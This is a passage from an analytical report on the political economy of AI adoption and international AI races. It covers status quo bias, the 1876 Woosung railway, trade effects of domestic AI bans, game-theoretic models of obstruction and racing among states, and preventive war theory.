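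(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −⅓

and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have left 60 people better off and raised total income by 20 units. The voters in this example are rational and have no particular dislike of risk.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a bad reform. Suppose ten of a hundred voters are sure to gain. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain 30 euros each and seventy will lose 6.70, but nobody knows who will gain. Each of the ninety expects to gain about 1.50, so everyone votes yes. The seventy then find out that they have lost and can vote to reverse the reform. When voters reject a good reform, however, nobody learns who would have gained, so they have no new reason to reconsider. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this difference favours the status quo.

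The forty losers could vote yes if the winners promised to compensate them, but nobody knows before the vote who will lose, and afterwards the sixty winners could use their majority to break the promise. Fernandez and Rodrik see the same pattern in trade reform. Governments in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opened their economies against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policy. All of those governments were authoritarian, so they did not have to win a vote.

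### The Woosung railway

The first commercial railway in China ran for little more than a year. From the 1840s, foreign merchants urged the ruling Qing dynasty to allow railways. Officials refused, arguing that trains would give foreign armies a route into the interior, take up farmland, disturb the feng shui of the landscape, and put porters and boatmen out of work, driving some to banditry. Even the Chinese officials who wanted railways insisted that China control them.

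Jardine, Matheson & Co., a British trading firm, built a railway without permission. Its backers bought a strip of land between Shanghai and the river port of Woosung (now Wusong), supposedly for a road. The rails arrived from Britain in December 1875. Shen Baozhen, the governor-general of the region, ordered work to stop once he learned that the road was a railway, but the company carried on under British protection, and the first section opened on 3 July 1876.

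The trains were popular. The line was only about 15 kilometres long, but it carried 187,876 passengers in its year of service and made profits comparable with those of British railways. On 3 August 1876 a train killed a local man. A Western court acquitted the driver, and China stationed troops along the track. In October the two governments agreed that China would buy the line for 285,000 taels of silver, about £95,000, in three instalments over a year, while Jardine went on running it. Local people petitioned to keep the trains. Shen answered with a petition against them, took possession in October 1877 and had the line dismantled. He meant to send the equipment to Taiwan, but it rusted on the shore. No railway connected Shanghai and Woosung again until 1898.

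Foreigners in Shanghai saw the episode as proof of Chinese backwardness, and that view lasted. Later historians are more sympathetic. *China's First Railroads*, a page on the scholarly East Asian history website Bodies and Structures 2.0, attributes the decision largely to worries about the line's political and economic effects, and to the throne never having given informed consent. Wang's *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (2015) describes Shen as a reformer who wanted the railway moved to Taiwan, and blames the Qing government's inability to raise money for large projects. Shen also had reason to fear the railway, because its owners planned to compete with a Chinese steamship company for freight, and British diplomats hoped to extend foreign privileges from Shanghai to Woosung.

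In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a foreign threat pushes a ruler to adopt a technology because he can use it to defend himself. China also faced a foreign threat, but it worked against adoption because the threatening foreigners owned the technology. A railway that belonged to Jardine did nothing for China's defence and might have helped an invader.

### What this predicts for AI

Most rulers have little reason to ban AI out of fear of losing power. Nineteenth-century emperors worried about crowds of factory workers, but AI needs few workers, and police can use it to read messages and recognise faces. It may well make many autocrats more secure. The Gulf monarchies have invested heavily in AI, although in this model their heavy dependence on oil income should by itself make them cautious. They are also entrenched, however, which makes adoption more likely in the model.

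Elected governments have more to fear from voters, and the public is uneasy about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that in the median of 25 countries, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at about half of adults, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). It was 16 percent in South Korea and 19 percent in India. A later poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported in Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern*, found that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

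People who worry about AI do not necessarily want to ban it, and some may worry less as they gain experience with it. In South Korea, 39 percent of people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center (2025). That would fit Fernandez and Rodrik's account of people who oppose a change until they learn how it affects them. But people who are already excited about AI may read more about it, and Americans have not become less worried as AI has become more familiar. Pew found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021.

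Organised workers can object to a new technology even where the public is relaxed about it. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea warned the company not to bring humanoid robots into its factories without the union's agreement. This was a demand on an employer, and much narrower than asking the government to keep AI out of the country.

Governments themselves are mostly promoting the use of AI. Britain published a plan in January 2025 to spread AI through the economy and public services, and the European Commission published a strategy in October for its adoption in industry and government. Such plans are easy to announce and do not show how much AI ministries actually use, but they suggest that these governments do not generally want to keep AI out.

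The status quo bias that Fernandez and Rodrik describe may also help AI. Companies in most industries can start using AI without permission, so a ban would be the reform with uncertain winners and losers, and the bias would make it harder to pass. The bias would still hinder AI in medicine, law and driving, where the rules often require a licensed human. Resistance is therefore more likely to protect some occupations than to keep AI out of a whole country.

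Governments have been more willing to refuse AI from a particular foreign country than to refuse AI altogether. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. All three kept using other AI. Like the Chinese officials who wanted railways under Chinese control, they objected to who controlled the technology. After the American cut-off of June 2026, other governments may start to apply the same reasoning to American systems.

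### What a ban at home cannot prevent

Banning a technology works best when people have to buy the product locally. Schmitz's *Resistance to Technology and Trade Between Areas* (1994) contrasts the construction industry, which has kept blocking new methods, with dairy farmers, who failed to block bST, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Milk can come from a farm in another region that uses the hormone, but a house has to be built where the buyer wants it. A later version by Holmes and Schmitz, *Resistance to New Technology and Trade Between Areas*, concludes that people have less reason to resist new technology when goods can move between areas. Translation and programming are even easier to trade between areas than milk.

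A hypothetical translator handles 100 documents a year at €400 each, half for customers at home and half for customers abroad, and earns €40,000. Then an AI system developed abroad pushes the world price down to €100. If her government bans AI translation, including imports, her home customers still pay €400, but her foreign customers pay only €100 or go elsewhere, so she earns at most €25,000.

Without the ban, she would earn €10,000 for the same amount of work. The ban is worth €15,000 a year to her, but her home customers pay that much more for their documents, so the country gains nothing. She loses the other €15,000, from exports, with or without the ban. The ban also stops her from using AI to translate more. Without the ban, she would earn €28,000 if a €2,000 subscription let her handle 300 documents a year and she found enough customers.

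A ban on AI at home may be worthwhile if it gives people time to retrain, or if voters care more about workers such as translators than about their customers. But it doesn't prevent losses through trade, and it widens any military gap because rivals' armies keep improving. These harms grow faster when other countries advance faster, so a government that keeps AI out to protect its workers or its own hold on power would lose less if progress also slowed abroad.

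## When obstructing pays better than joining

A state that wants AI progress abroad to slow may still be unwise to obstruct it, because the attempt may fail and the leading state may retaliate. A simple calculation gives the expected loss from that progress above which obstruction is worthwhile for a state acting alone.

### The calculation for one state

Let *J* be the state's payoff if the transition to an AI economy goes ahead and the state joins on the best terms it can get. Let *D* be its payoff if the transition comes late or not at all. Obstruction delays or prevents the transition with probability *q*. The state's total loss from obstructing is *k*, which includes the direct expense, any retaliation and any lost access to foreign AI.

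By joining, the state gets *J*. By obstructing, it gets *D* with probability *q* and *J* the rest of the time, and it pays *k* either way. Obstruction is therefore better only if

*q*(*D* − *J*) > *k*

When *D* is 100, *q* is 0.1 and *k* is 5, the state's choice depends on *J*. If *J* is 90, the state loses 10 in the transition, and a one-in-ten chance of avoiding that loss is worth only 1, which is less than *k*. The state joins, although it knows that AI will leave it worse off. If *J* is 20, the same chance is worth 8, so the state obstructs even though it will probably fail. The two choices are equal when *J* is 50, so with these values of *q* and *k*, obstruction makes sense only if a country expects to lose more than half of what it has.

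Most of the losses that economists have modelled are much smaller than that. The 7 percent fall in income in the example based on Korinek and Stiglitz's model would make obstruction worth 0.7, and the 21 percent fall in Samuelson's milder case would make it worth 2.1. In the IMF's projections every region gains, so *J* is higher than *D* and there is no loss for obstruction to prevent. A government would arrive at a *J* of 20 only if it expected something like Davidson's runaway growth or feared for its security.

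The chance of success matters just as much. Few countries could delay frontier AI on their own, though a group might have a better chance. If *q* is 0.01, obstruction is worth at most 1, even to a state that stands to lose everything.

Treating *k* as a fixed number also ignores that the leader is most likely to punish the state after a failed attempt. Suppose obstruction costs 2 at the start, and the leader takes away another 10 if the attempt fails. Then *k* is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and even the state with a *J* of 20 should join. But a state that expects almost nothing from the transition is hard to deter by withdrawing benefits. If *J* is only 5, the leader can take away at most 5, so *k* is 6.5, which is less than the 9.5 that obstruction is worth.

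### What a delay is worth

Setting *D* to 100 assumes the delay is permanent. Obstruction would more likely cause a delay of a few years, and its value would then depend on what the state can do in that time.

Suppose a government looks twenty years ahead and values each year before the transition at 5 and each year after it at 1. It gets 100 with no transition and 20 with an immediate one, as before. The table shows what happens if successful obstruction delays the transition by four years.

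| Result of successful obstruction | *D* | *q*(*D* − *J*) | Choice when *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transition never happens | 100 | 8 | Obstruct |
| Four years' delay, then the same transition | 36 | 1.6 | Join |
| Four years' delay, during which the state catches up enough to make later years worth 4 | 84 | 6.4 | Obstruct |
| Four years' delay, with an even chance of an agreement that makes later years worth 4.5 | 64 | 4.4 | Join |

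A delay that changes nothing else would have to last more than twelve years to be worthwhile. Four years are enough if a trailing state can use them to build its own AI industry. This works only if the obstruction slows the leader more than the trailing state, so damaging one rival's laboratories would help that state more than a worldwide limit on computing power.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which tries to forecast how superpowers and middle powers will behave, assumes that once AI has automated most AI research, a leader's advantage can only grow. If that is right, a state that wants time to catch up has to gain it before then.

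An agreement can be worth more to a lagging country than catching up, but only if the leader signs it and keeps to it. The last row assumes a 50 percent chance of an agreement, and obstruction would leave the country slightly worse off. Obstruction would be worthwhile if that chance were at least 61 percent.

### Two equal rivals

So far this report has assumed that the leader carries on regardless of what the other state does, but in a race each side's choice affects the other's. The simplest model of such a race is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The model has two identical countries, as the United States and China might be if neither had a lead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and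 military work.

One of the two countries is certain to develop AGI first. It receives *A*, while the other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller amount, *B*. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on safety. If both do the same, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

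Accelerating alone therefore gives a country an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and its best choice depends on whether this gain is larger than *c*. With *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 18. The table shows one country's payoffs for a low and a high value of *c*.

| | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | Both accelerate | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 | 70 | 78 | 60 | 42 |
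| *c* = 25 | 70 | 63 | 45 | 27 |

In the first row, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Both end up with 60, when they could have had 70 by holding back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and in a single round a promise to hold back gives little assurance because each side gains by breaking it. In the second row, a country that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to do the same, but if the rival accelerates, it does better by accelerating too.

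Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI appears closer. When *c* is 10, accelerating alone has a net benefit of 8. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable if holding back earns at least about 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, holding back has to earn at least 8 more. Restraint is easier if the countries can also punish each other in later rounds, but only if each can detect what the other is doing.

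Assuming that the countries are identical is strange when the race has a clear leader, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the two real countries may also want different things, with the United States more interested in building the best models and China possibly more interested in spreading their use.

### The runner-up's reasons to race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of equality and gives one of two states competing for superintelligence a lead. Each state can race, or pause to make its system as safe as possible. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, and a winner that paused has none. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, each state loses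 *C*, which can be greater than 1.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When the leader pauses, the trailing state should pause too if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15)(1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ))*P* − 1

When the leader races, the trailing state should pause only if

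*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15)(*e*^(0.15/σ) − 1)*P* − 1

The leader's conditions are the same, with 1 − *P* in place of *P*. The next table gives the results for *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. Each figure in the last four columns shows how bad loss of control has to be, relative to the value of a safe win, before that state prefers to pause.

| Size of lead | Leader's chance of winning | Leader, if rival pauses | Trailing state, if rival pauses | Leader, if rival races | Trailing state, if rival races |
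|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Always pauses | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

The trailing state needs a much stronger reason to stop racing than the leader does, and a bigger lead makes it even more reluctant. With a lead of 0.1, the trailing state can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent by racing if the leader pauses. If the trailing state pauses, the leader can raise its chance only from 73 to 92 percent. The leader would probably win anyway, so racing mostly adds danger.

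Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". In *Preemption*, both states race. In *Trust*, both would be content to pause together, but each would race if it expected the other to. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses whatever happens and the trailing state uses the opportunity to overtake it, so a responsible leader can't end the race by example. *Subversion* appears in the bottom row of the table when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6.

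The trailing state is more willing to pause when uncertainty is greater or when the loser keeps a share of the benefits. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, with the lead still at 0.1, its thresholds fall from 2.8 and 13.4 to 1.2 and 2.9, because racing no longer improves its chances as much. If the loser instead keeps a share of the benefits, with *W* at 0.7, the thresholds fall to 1.7 and 9.1. A leader that wanted its rival to stop could therefore make pausing more attractive by promising to share what it built, if the rival believed the promise.

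In this model, both states use a pause to make their systems safe, but one of them still wins afterward, with the same odds as before. The trailing state therefore gains safety from a joint pause but does not catch up.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. They cite expert statements, polls in which a majority of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the network of government AI safety institutes that countries agreed to form in 2024. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Some of their evidence is also out of date, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that adapts the paper for general readers, they accept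 that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

### Whether the state behind should pause alone

Objections to pausing AI development alone usually concern the United States. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral American moratorium would give China "an enormous advantage". A country that is behind would have even less reason to pause alone, because its pause would do so little to make the world safer.

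With a lead of 0.1 and both states racing, the chance of losing control is 15 percent. If the trailing state stops and the leader doesn't, the chance falls only to 13.9 percent, because the leader will probably win and is still cutting corners. The trailing state's chance of winning drops from 27 to 8 percent. For stopping to be worthwhile, it would have to consider loss of control more than 13 times as bad as winning is good. A government that equates loss of control with human extinction might well do so, but one that imagines a very bad accident probably would not.

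In RAND's model, the full shared cost *c* arises as soon as either country accelerates, so holding back alone never helps.

The argument for pausing first is better. Suppose *C* is 3 and the lead is 0.1. According to the table, the leader would race if the trailing state raced and pause if it paused. Once the leader had stopped, the trailing state would prefer to stay paused. The trailing state can therefore end the race by pausing first, provided the leader can see the pause and has time to respond. If *C* were 2, the leader would still follow, but the trailing state would be tempted to start again, so it would need a way to commit to staying paused.

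This depends on the leader having no other reason to hurry. Frontier American companies also compete with one another, and they might keep hurrying even if every Chinese laboratory closed. Roussel and colleagues list such domestic rivalries among the things they left out. A runner-up that stopped first would take a large risk on a foreign country's politics.

Most other countries do not build frontier systems, so they have no development to pause. Refusing to use such systems at home would hurt these countries and have little effect abroad, as described earlier for translators.

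### A race that neither side wants

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for superintelligence. It starts from two assumptions that supporters of a race also make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care above all about survival. It then argues that a state with these beliefs should be afraid to race even if it expects to finish first.

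Rivals might attack a country before it finishes building a powerful AI system. The country might also lose control of the system, and one strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten the survival of the state that built it. Even a system that obeyed would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home, which could end democracy in a country like the United States.

If these dangers are serious, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0.) Racing against a cautious rival brings 2 instead of 10, so the only reason to race is fear that the other side is racing.

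A state can have good reason to hold back even if it doubts that its rival will. Let *h* be the probability that the rival is holding back. A state expects 10*h* if it holds back and 2*h* + (1 − *h*) if it races, so it should hold back whenever *h* is above one in nine. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence. But the threshold depends heavily on how much racing alone is worth. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the other was holding back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

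Katzke and Futerman show how distrust can still start a race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent risk that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will then build the system because that seems less risky than holding back. Reliable evidence that China had stopped would remove this reason to build.

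The weakest part of the argument is probably the danger to democracy. An authoritarian ruler has no democracy to lose, and a leader who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power. The assumption that states want only security also excludes governments that want to dominate others. And if military gains from AI came gradually, rivals could keep up, which would weaken the reason to race and reduce the danger of attack.

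They are hopeful about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than in 2026, when the most capable systems are commercial products and companies use the same kind of chips to train them and to serve customers.

Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his model, the United States and China can sabotage each other, and the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though they would grow fastest by cooperating. New weapons, the possibility of striking first and repeated play all make the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could help, so its effect depends on what the players can do to each other. Root agrees with the others that a large enough shared danger could make cooperation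 possible.

In all these models, the case for restraint gets stronger as the shared danger grows. A trailing state that fears losing control of AI can therefore offer its rival a joint pause that would benefit both. If it mainly fears being poor or weak, a pause would require the leader to give up an advantage, so the trailing state would have to offer something in return.

### Countries outside the race

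Roussel and colleagues include only two players in their models because, they argue, few states have the chips and researchers to build superintelligence. That is reasonable for predicting who will win, but it makes the models less useful for the roughly 190 countries that cannot take part.

Because Roussel and colleagues' model assumes that racing costs nothing, a state in the model races against a pausing leader even to raise its chance of winning from 0.7 to 2.9 percent, unless *C* is above 4.1. A real country would have to pay to race, and in this position it would spend the money on something else.

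RAND's payoffs suggest that such a country, which has no chance of getting *A*, would prefer restraint whenever there is any shared danger. It receives *B* if the two rivals hold back and *B* − *c* if they race. With *B* at 40 and *c* at 25, it receives 40 under restraint and 15 in a race. If *k* is 5, then by the one-state calculation it should obstruct only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. Many countries could want the race to stop but be right not to obstruct it, because their chance of success is too low.

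A country outside the race that makes essential chips or machines can change who is likely to win, and the racers may offer it something for its help. Because the United States needs help from liberal middle powers against China, Forethought advises them to insist on continued access to frontier AI in return. For these countries the rivalry may raise *J*, because a leader without a competitor would have less reason to be generous. None of the two-player models can capture this effect.

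Restraint would probably be harder if more countries built frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues base this expectation on earlier work on AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

### How the speed and spread of progress change the answer

A middle power has to estimate *J* without knowing how AI will develop. In an October 2026 paper for Carnegie, Winter-Levy and two colleagues describe four scenarios, each with its own best strategy. The scenarios differ in whether progress is fast or slow and whether the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap or open ones, is small or large.

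| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Where the premium is small, *J* depends mostly on how well a country's own companies and ministries use the technology. The faster the technology improves, the more a country loses by being slow to use it. Obstruction would also achieve very little, because stopping one laboratory would leave several others with similar systems. *D* − *J* and *q* are therefore both small.

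Chokepoint World, by contrast, favours obstruction in all three respects. Winter-Levy and his colleagues describe it as a future in which better AI needs ever more computing power, companies find ways to stop competitors from copying their models, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Countries without access could fall a long way behind, so *D* − *J* may be large. The frontier would depend on a few companies and suppliers, so a well-placed saboteur or supplier would have a better chance of causing a delay. And a country that the leader has already cut off has less access to lose.

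Yet a supplier in that world can usually do better by bargaining, as Winter-Levy and his colleagues advise. If the Netherlands can trade its chip-making machines for guaranteed access to frontier AI, its *J* rises and it no longer needs to obstruct. The states most able to slow AI by withholding supplies are therefore mostly the ones that can expect a good deal. China and Russia are exceptions, since Washington is unlikely to offer either its best systems on any terms.

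Nobody knows which scenario will come about, and the world may move from one to another. Suppose a government sees a 75 percent chance of a small-premium world in which *J* is 90, and a 25 percent chance of a Chokepoint World in which *J* is 20. Its average *J* is 72.5. With *D* at 100 and the same odds and costs as before, obstruction is worth 2.75, below its cost of 5. The government should join for now and look for leverage in case the Chokepoint World comes about. Winter-Levy and his colleagues conclude that leverage over the supply chain is useful in almost every scenario, but warn that countries that wait for certainty may be too late to gain that leverage.

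Another argument for patience is that terms for buyers should improve over time if the United States has only a narrow and probably shrinking period in which to shape how AI spreads between countries, though in Chokepoint World they would get worse. That short period is a premise of Stanford FSI's memo on the subject, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*.

### The case for adoption

Most advice to middle powers is about raising *J*. In *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries were never going to win the race to build frontier AI, but can still compete, and even lead, in adopting it across their economies and governments. They have working institutions and industries to transform, which the poorest countries often lack. Leicht and Ball think middle powers that close their borders to AI, or wait for a home-grown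 alternative that never comes, are likely to fail.

In the model, adoption can remove the reason to obstruct. The state with a *J* of 20 needs to raise it above 50, and better hospitals, factories and tax offices might do that. But these gains depend on continued access to foreign AI. Suppose full adoption makes *J* 70 if access lasts, but leaves the state with only 10 if the leader cuts it off after it has come to depend on the technology. If the chance of a cut-off is *r*, then *J* is 70 − 60*r*, which stays above 50 only while *r* is below one in three.

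Adoption also gives a country more to lose by obstructing. A country that runs its power grid on American AI would suffer badly if Washington withdrew it, so *k* might rise from 5 to 12. The country would then be unable to obstruct even if the promised gains never arrived. Leicht and Ball recognise this problem. They want governments to answer first what arrangements could guarantee long-term access, and they also ask how countries can support their citizens when income moves to the places where AI is built. Their case for adoption is strongest where those questions have good answers.

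The economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, thinks that closer integration with American laboratories would be a trap for European industry and lead to its further capture. She also rejects the idea that frontier models are the source of all value. If she is right about this, Europe can use cheaper models and has little to fear from being cut off. That is a reason to avoid dependence on one supplier, but it does not support slowing AI down. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that middle powers cannot match the United States or China alone but can preserve some independence by working together.

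Leicht is far from certain that adoption will be enough. In *Import Imperatives*, he urges middle powers to import frontier systems, and he co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote those exports. But in an interview with Reed on 19 June 2026, a week after the American cut-off began, he suggested that countries should also ask what will remain scarce if intelligence becomes abundant. Reed's summary calls this an imperfect fix because the United States would still have more leverage and could try to replace whatever it was buying.

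Governments may also wait too long to join. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that many middle powers underestimate how fast AI is moving and are damaging their own positions as a result. A country that hesitates while its position is still good could end up with no useful industry to offer and no reliable access to AI. Its *J* would then be low enough to make obstruction tempting, although it would probably have little power to obstruct.

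Adopting AI helps a state least when its main fear is a rival's military. China can put AI into every factory and still face an American military with better systems. How much China gains from joining depends on how far ahead the United States gets and what it does with that lead, and China can't determine either by making its own economy more efficient.

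## Why a declining state may strike before the balance shifts

If American AI keeps pulling ahead, China may never again be as strong relative to the United States as it is today. A government that believes this has a reason to act early, because its threats will count for less each year. Scholars of international relations call an attack made for this reason *preventive*, as distinct from a *preemptive* attack, which a state launches because it thinks its rival is about to strike.

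### A promise the rising state cannot make

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is a commitment problem like the one between a ruler and his opponents. A state growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it can demand a better one.

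In each period of his model, two states divide something of value, such as influence over a region. The whole prize is worth 1 per period, and if the states fight, the winner takes all of it from then on. The declining state has a probability *p*₁ of winning a war now and a lower probability *p*₂ from the next period onwards. Fighting reduces its payoff by *c*. Each period counts *d* times as much as the one before, so owning the whole prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − *d*), or 10 when *d* is 0.9.

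By attacking now, the declining state expects

*p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c*

If it waits, the most its rival can offer this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the rival will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is whatever the declining state would then expect from fighting. Waiting therefore brings at most

1 + *d*(*p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*)

The table compares the two when *d* is 0.9, *p*₁ is 0.5 and *c* is 1.

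| Chance of winning from next period | Attack now | Most that waiting can bring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.0 | 4.15 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 | Attack |

In the second row, the rising state would rather promise a generous share later than fight now, but both sides know that nobody could hold it to that promise once it was stronger. War follows even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, and Fearon stresses that it need not expect an attack.

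If the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 0.45, it does better to wait, however little war costs. If that chance will fall to 0.2, Fearon's condition for war makes attacking worthwhile whenever the cost of war, *c*, is below 22. That limit is far too high, since the whole prize is worth only 10. It results from his formula allowing the declining state's later share to drop below zero. If the share cannot go below zero, the limit is 4, which is still 40 percent of the prize.

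### Why the shift must be large and fast

Rearranging the two expressions shows how far the declining state's chance of winning must fall in a single period before it attacks:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*₂) + *c*(1 − *d*)²

With *c* at 1, a fall to 0.45 would have to exceed 6.5 percentage points to prompt a strike, but it is only 5 points. A fall to 0.2 would have to exceed 9 points, and it is 30. The rising state can make up for a small loss by conceding one period's prize, but it can't make up for a large one because that is all it can give before the balance shifts.

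The speed of the shift matters for the same reason. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in six equal steps, one per period. It ends up just as weak as it would after a sudden drop, but it never does better by attacking, because at each step the rising state can offer enough to make waiting worthwhile. A rival that makes the same gain all at once cannot offer enough to prevent an attack.

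These thresholds also depend on the state's patience. If *d* is 0.95, the prize is worth 20, and even the 5-point fall makes attack worthwhile when *c* is below 9. A patient state cares less about one period of concessions, and because Fearon's cost of war is a fixed amount, it shrinks relative to the prize as the future counts for more.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) avoids this by assuming that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. He also lets the declining state make the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. Both changes affect the answer. The next table shows the fraction below which war's destruction must fall in his version for the declining state to gain by attacking.

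| Fall in the chance of winning | *d* = 0.9 | *d* close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 50 to 45 percent | Never pays | Less than about 5 percent |
| From 50 to 20 percent | Less than about 18 percent | Less than about 23 percent |

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts more in one period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. He measures a state's power by what it could secure by fighting.

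The rule also covers preemptive attack. Suppose each of two very patient states has a 60 percent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40 percent chance if its rival does. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a 20-point shift in power toward the rival. If war would destroy less than a sixth of the prize, no agreement is safe from a first strike.

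Concessions can have the same effect when they make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin wanted in order to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust him to stop there. The refusal led to a war that both governments had wanted to avoid.

Powell also describes a reason to fight that does not require a shift in power. A state that deters a rival must keep paying for armed forces indefinitely, and it may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper. That could matter in a long arms race, where even a side that keeps up spends heavily just to maintain its position.

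Governments have thought this way before. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk war.

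### Suspicion that a rival is arming

Fearon and Powell assume that the shift in power happens on its own. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro instead considered a rival that chooses whether to arm. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that new weapons take time to build, so a declining state that can see the work has time to attack before they are ready. A rival that knows this will not start building, so there is no war. On this view, preventive war requires doubt about whether the rival is arming.

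With the earlier numbers, a declining state may do better by attacking even if it thinks its rival is probably not arming. When *c* is 1, attacking is worth 4. Waiting is worth at most 1.9 if the rival is secretly arming. If the rival is not arming, the declining state's chance of winning stays at 0.5, and waiting is worth at most 4.6. Attacking is therefore better than waiting once the probability that the rival is arming exceeds about 22 percent. A government that attacks when it is 25 percent sure will, if that estimate is sound, be attacking a harmless programme three times out of four. If *c* is 3, the threshold rises to 44 percent.

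In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over a weapons programme that turned out not to exist. Debs and Monteiro present the invasion as a rational war. Spaniel, a political scientist, argues on the blog The Duck of Minerva that imperfect information cannot explain why the United States went ahead, because Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting.

Governments are much less certain when judging foreign AI programmes, because nobody knows how much military power a given system would provide. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that fear of an advantage could be enough to start a conflict, even if that advantage is technically impossible.

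### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the best historical test of this theory. A country's first bomb can abruptly shift the balance with a rival, but building it takes years and requires large facilities that the rival can attack. If declining states strike before the balance shifts, they should have attacked these facilities.

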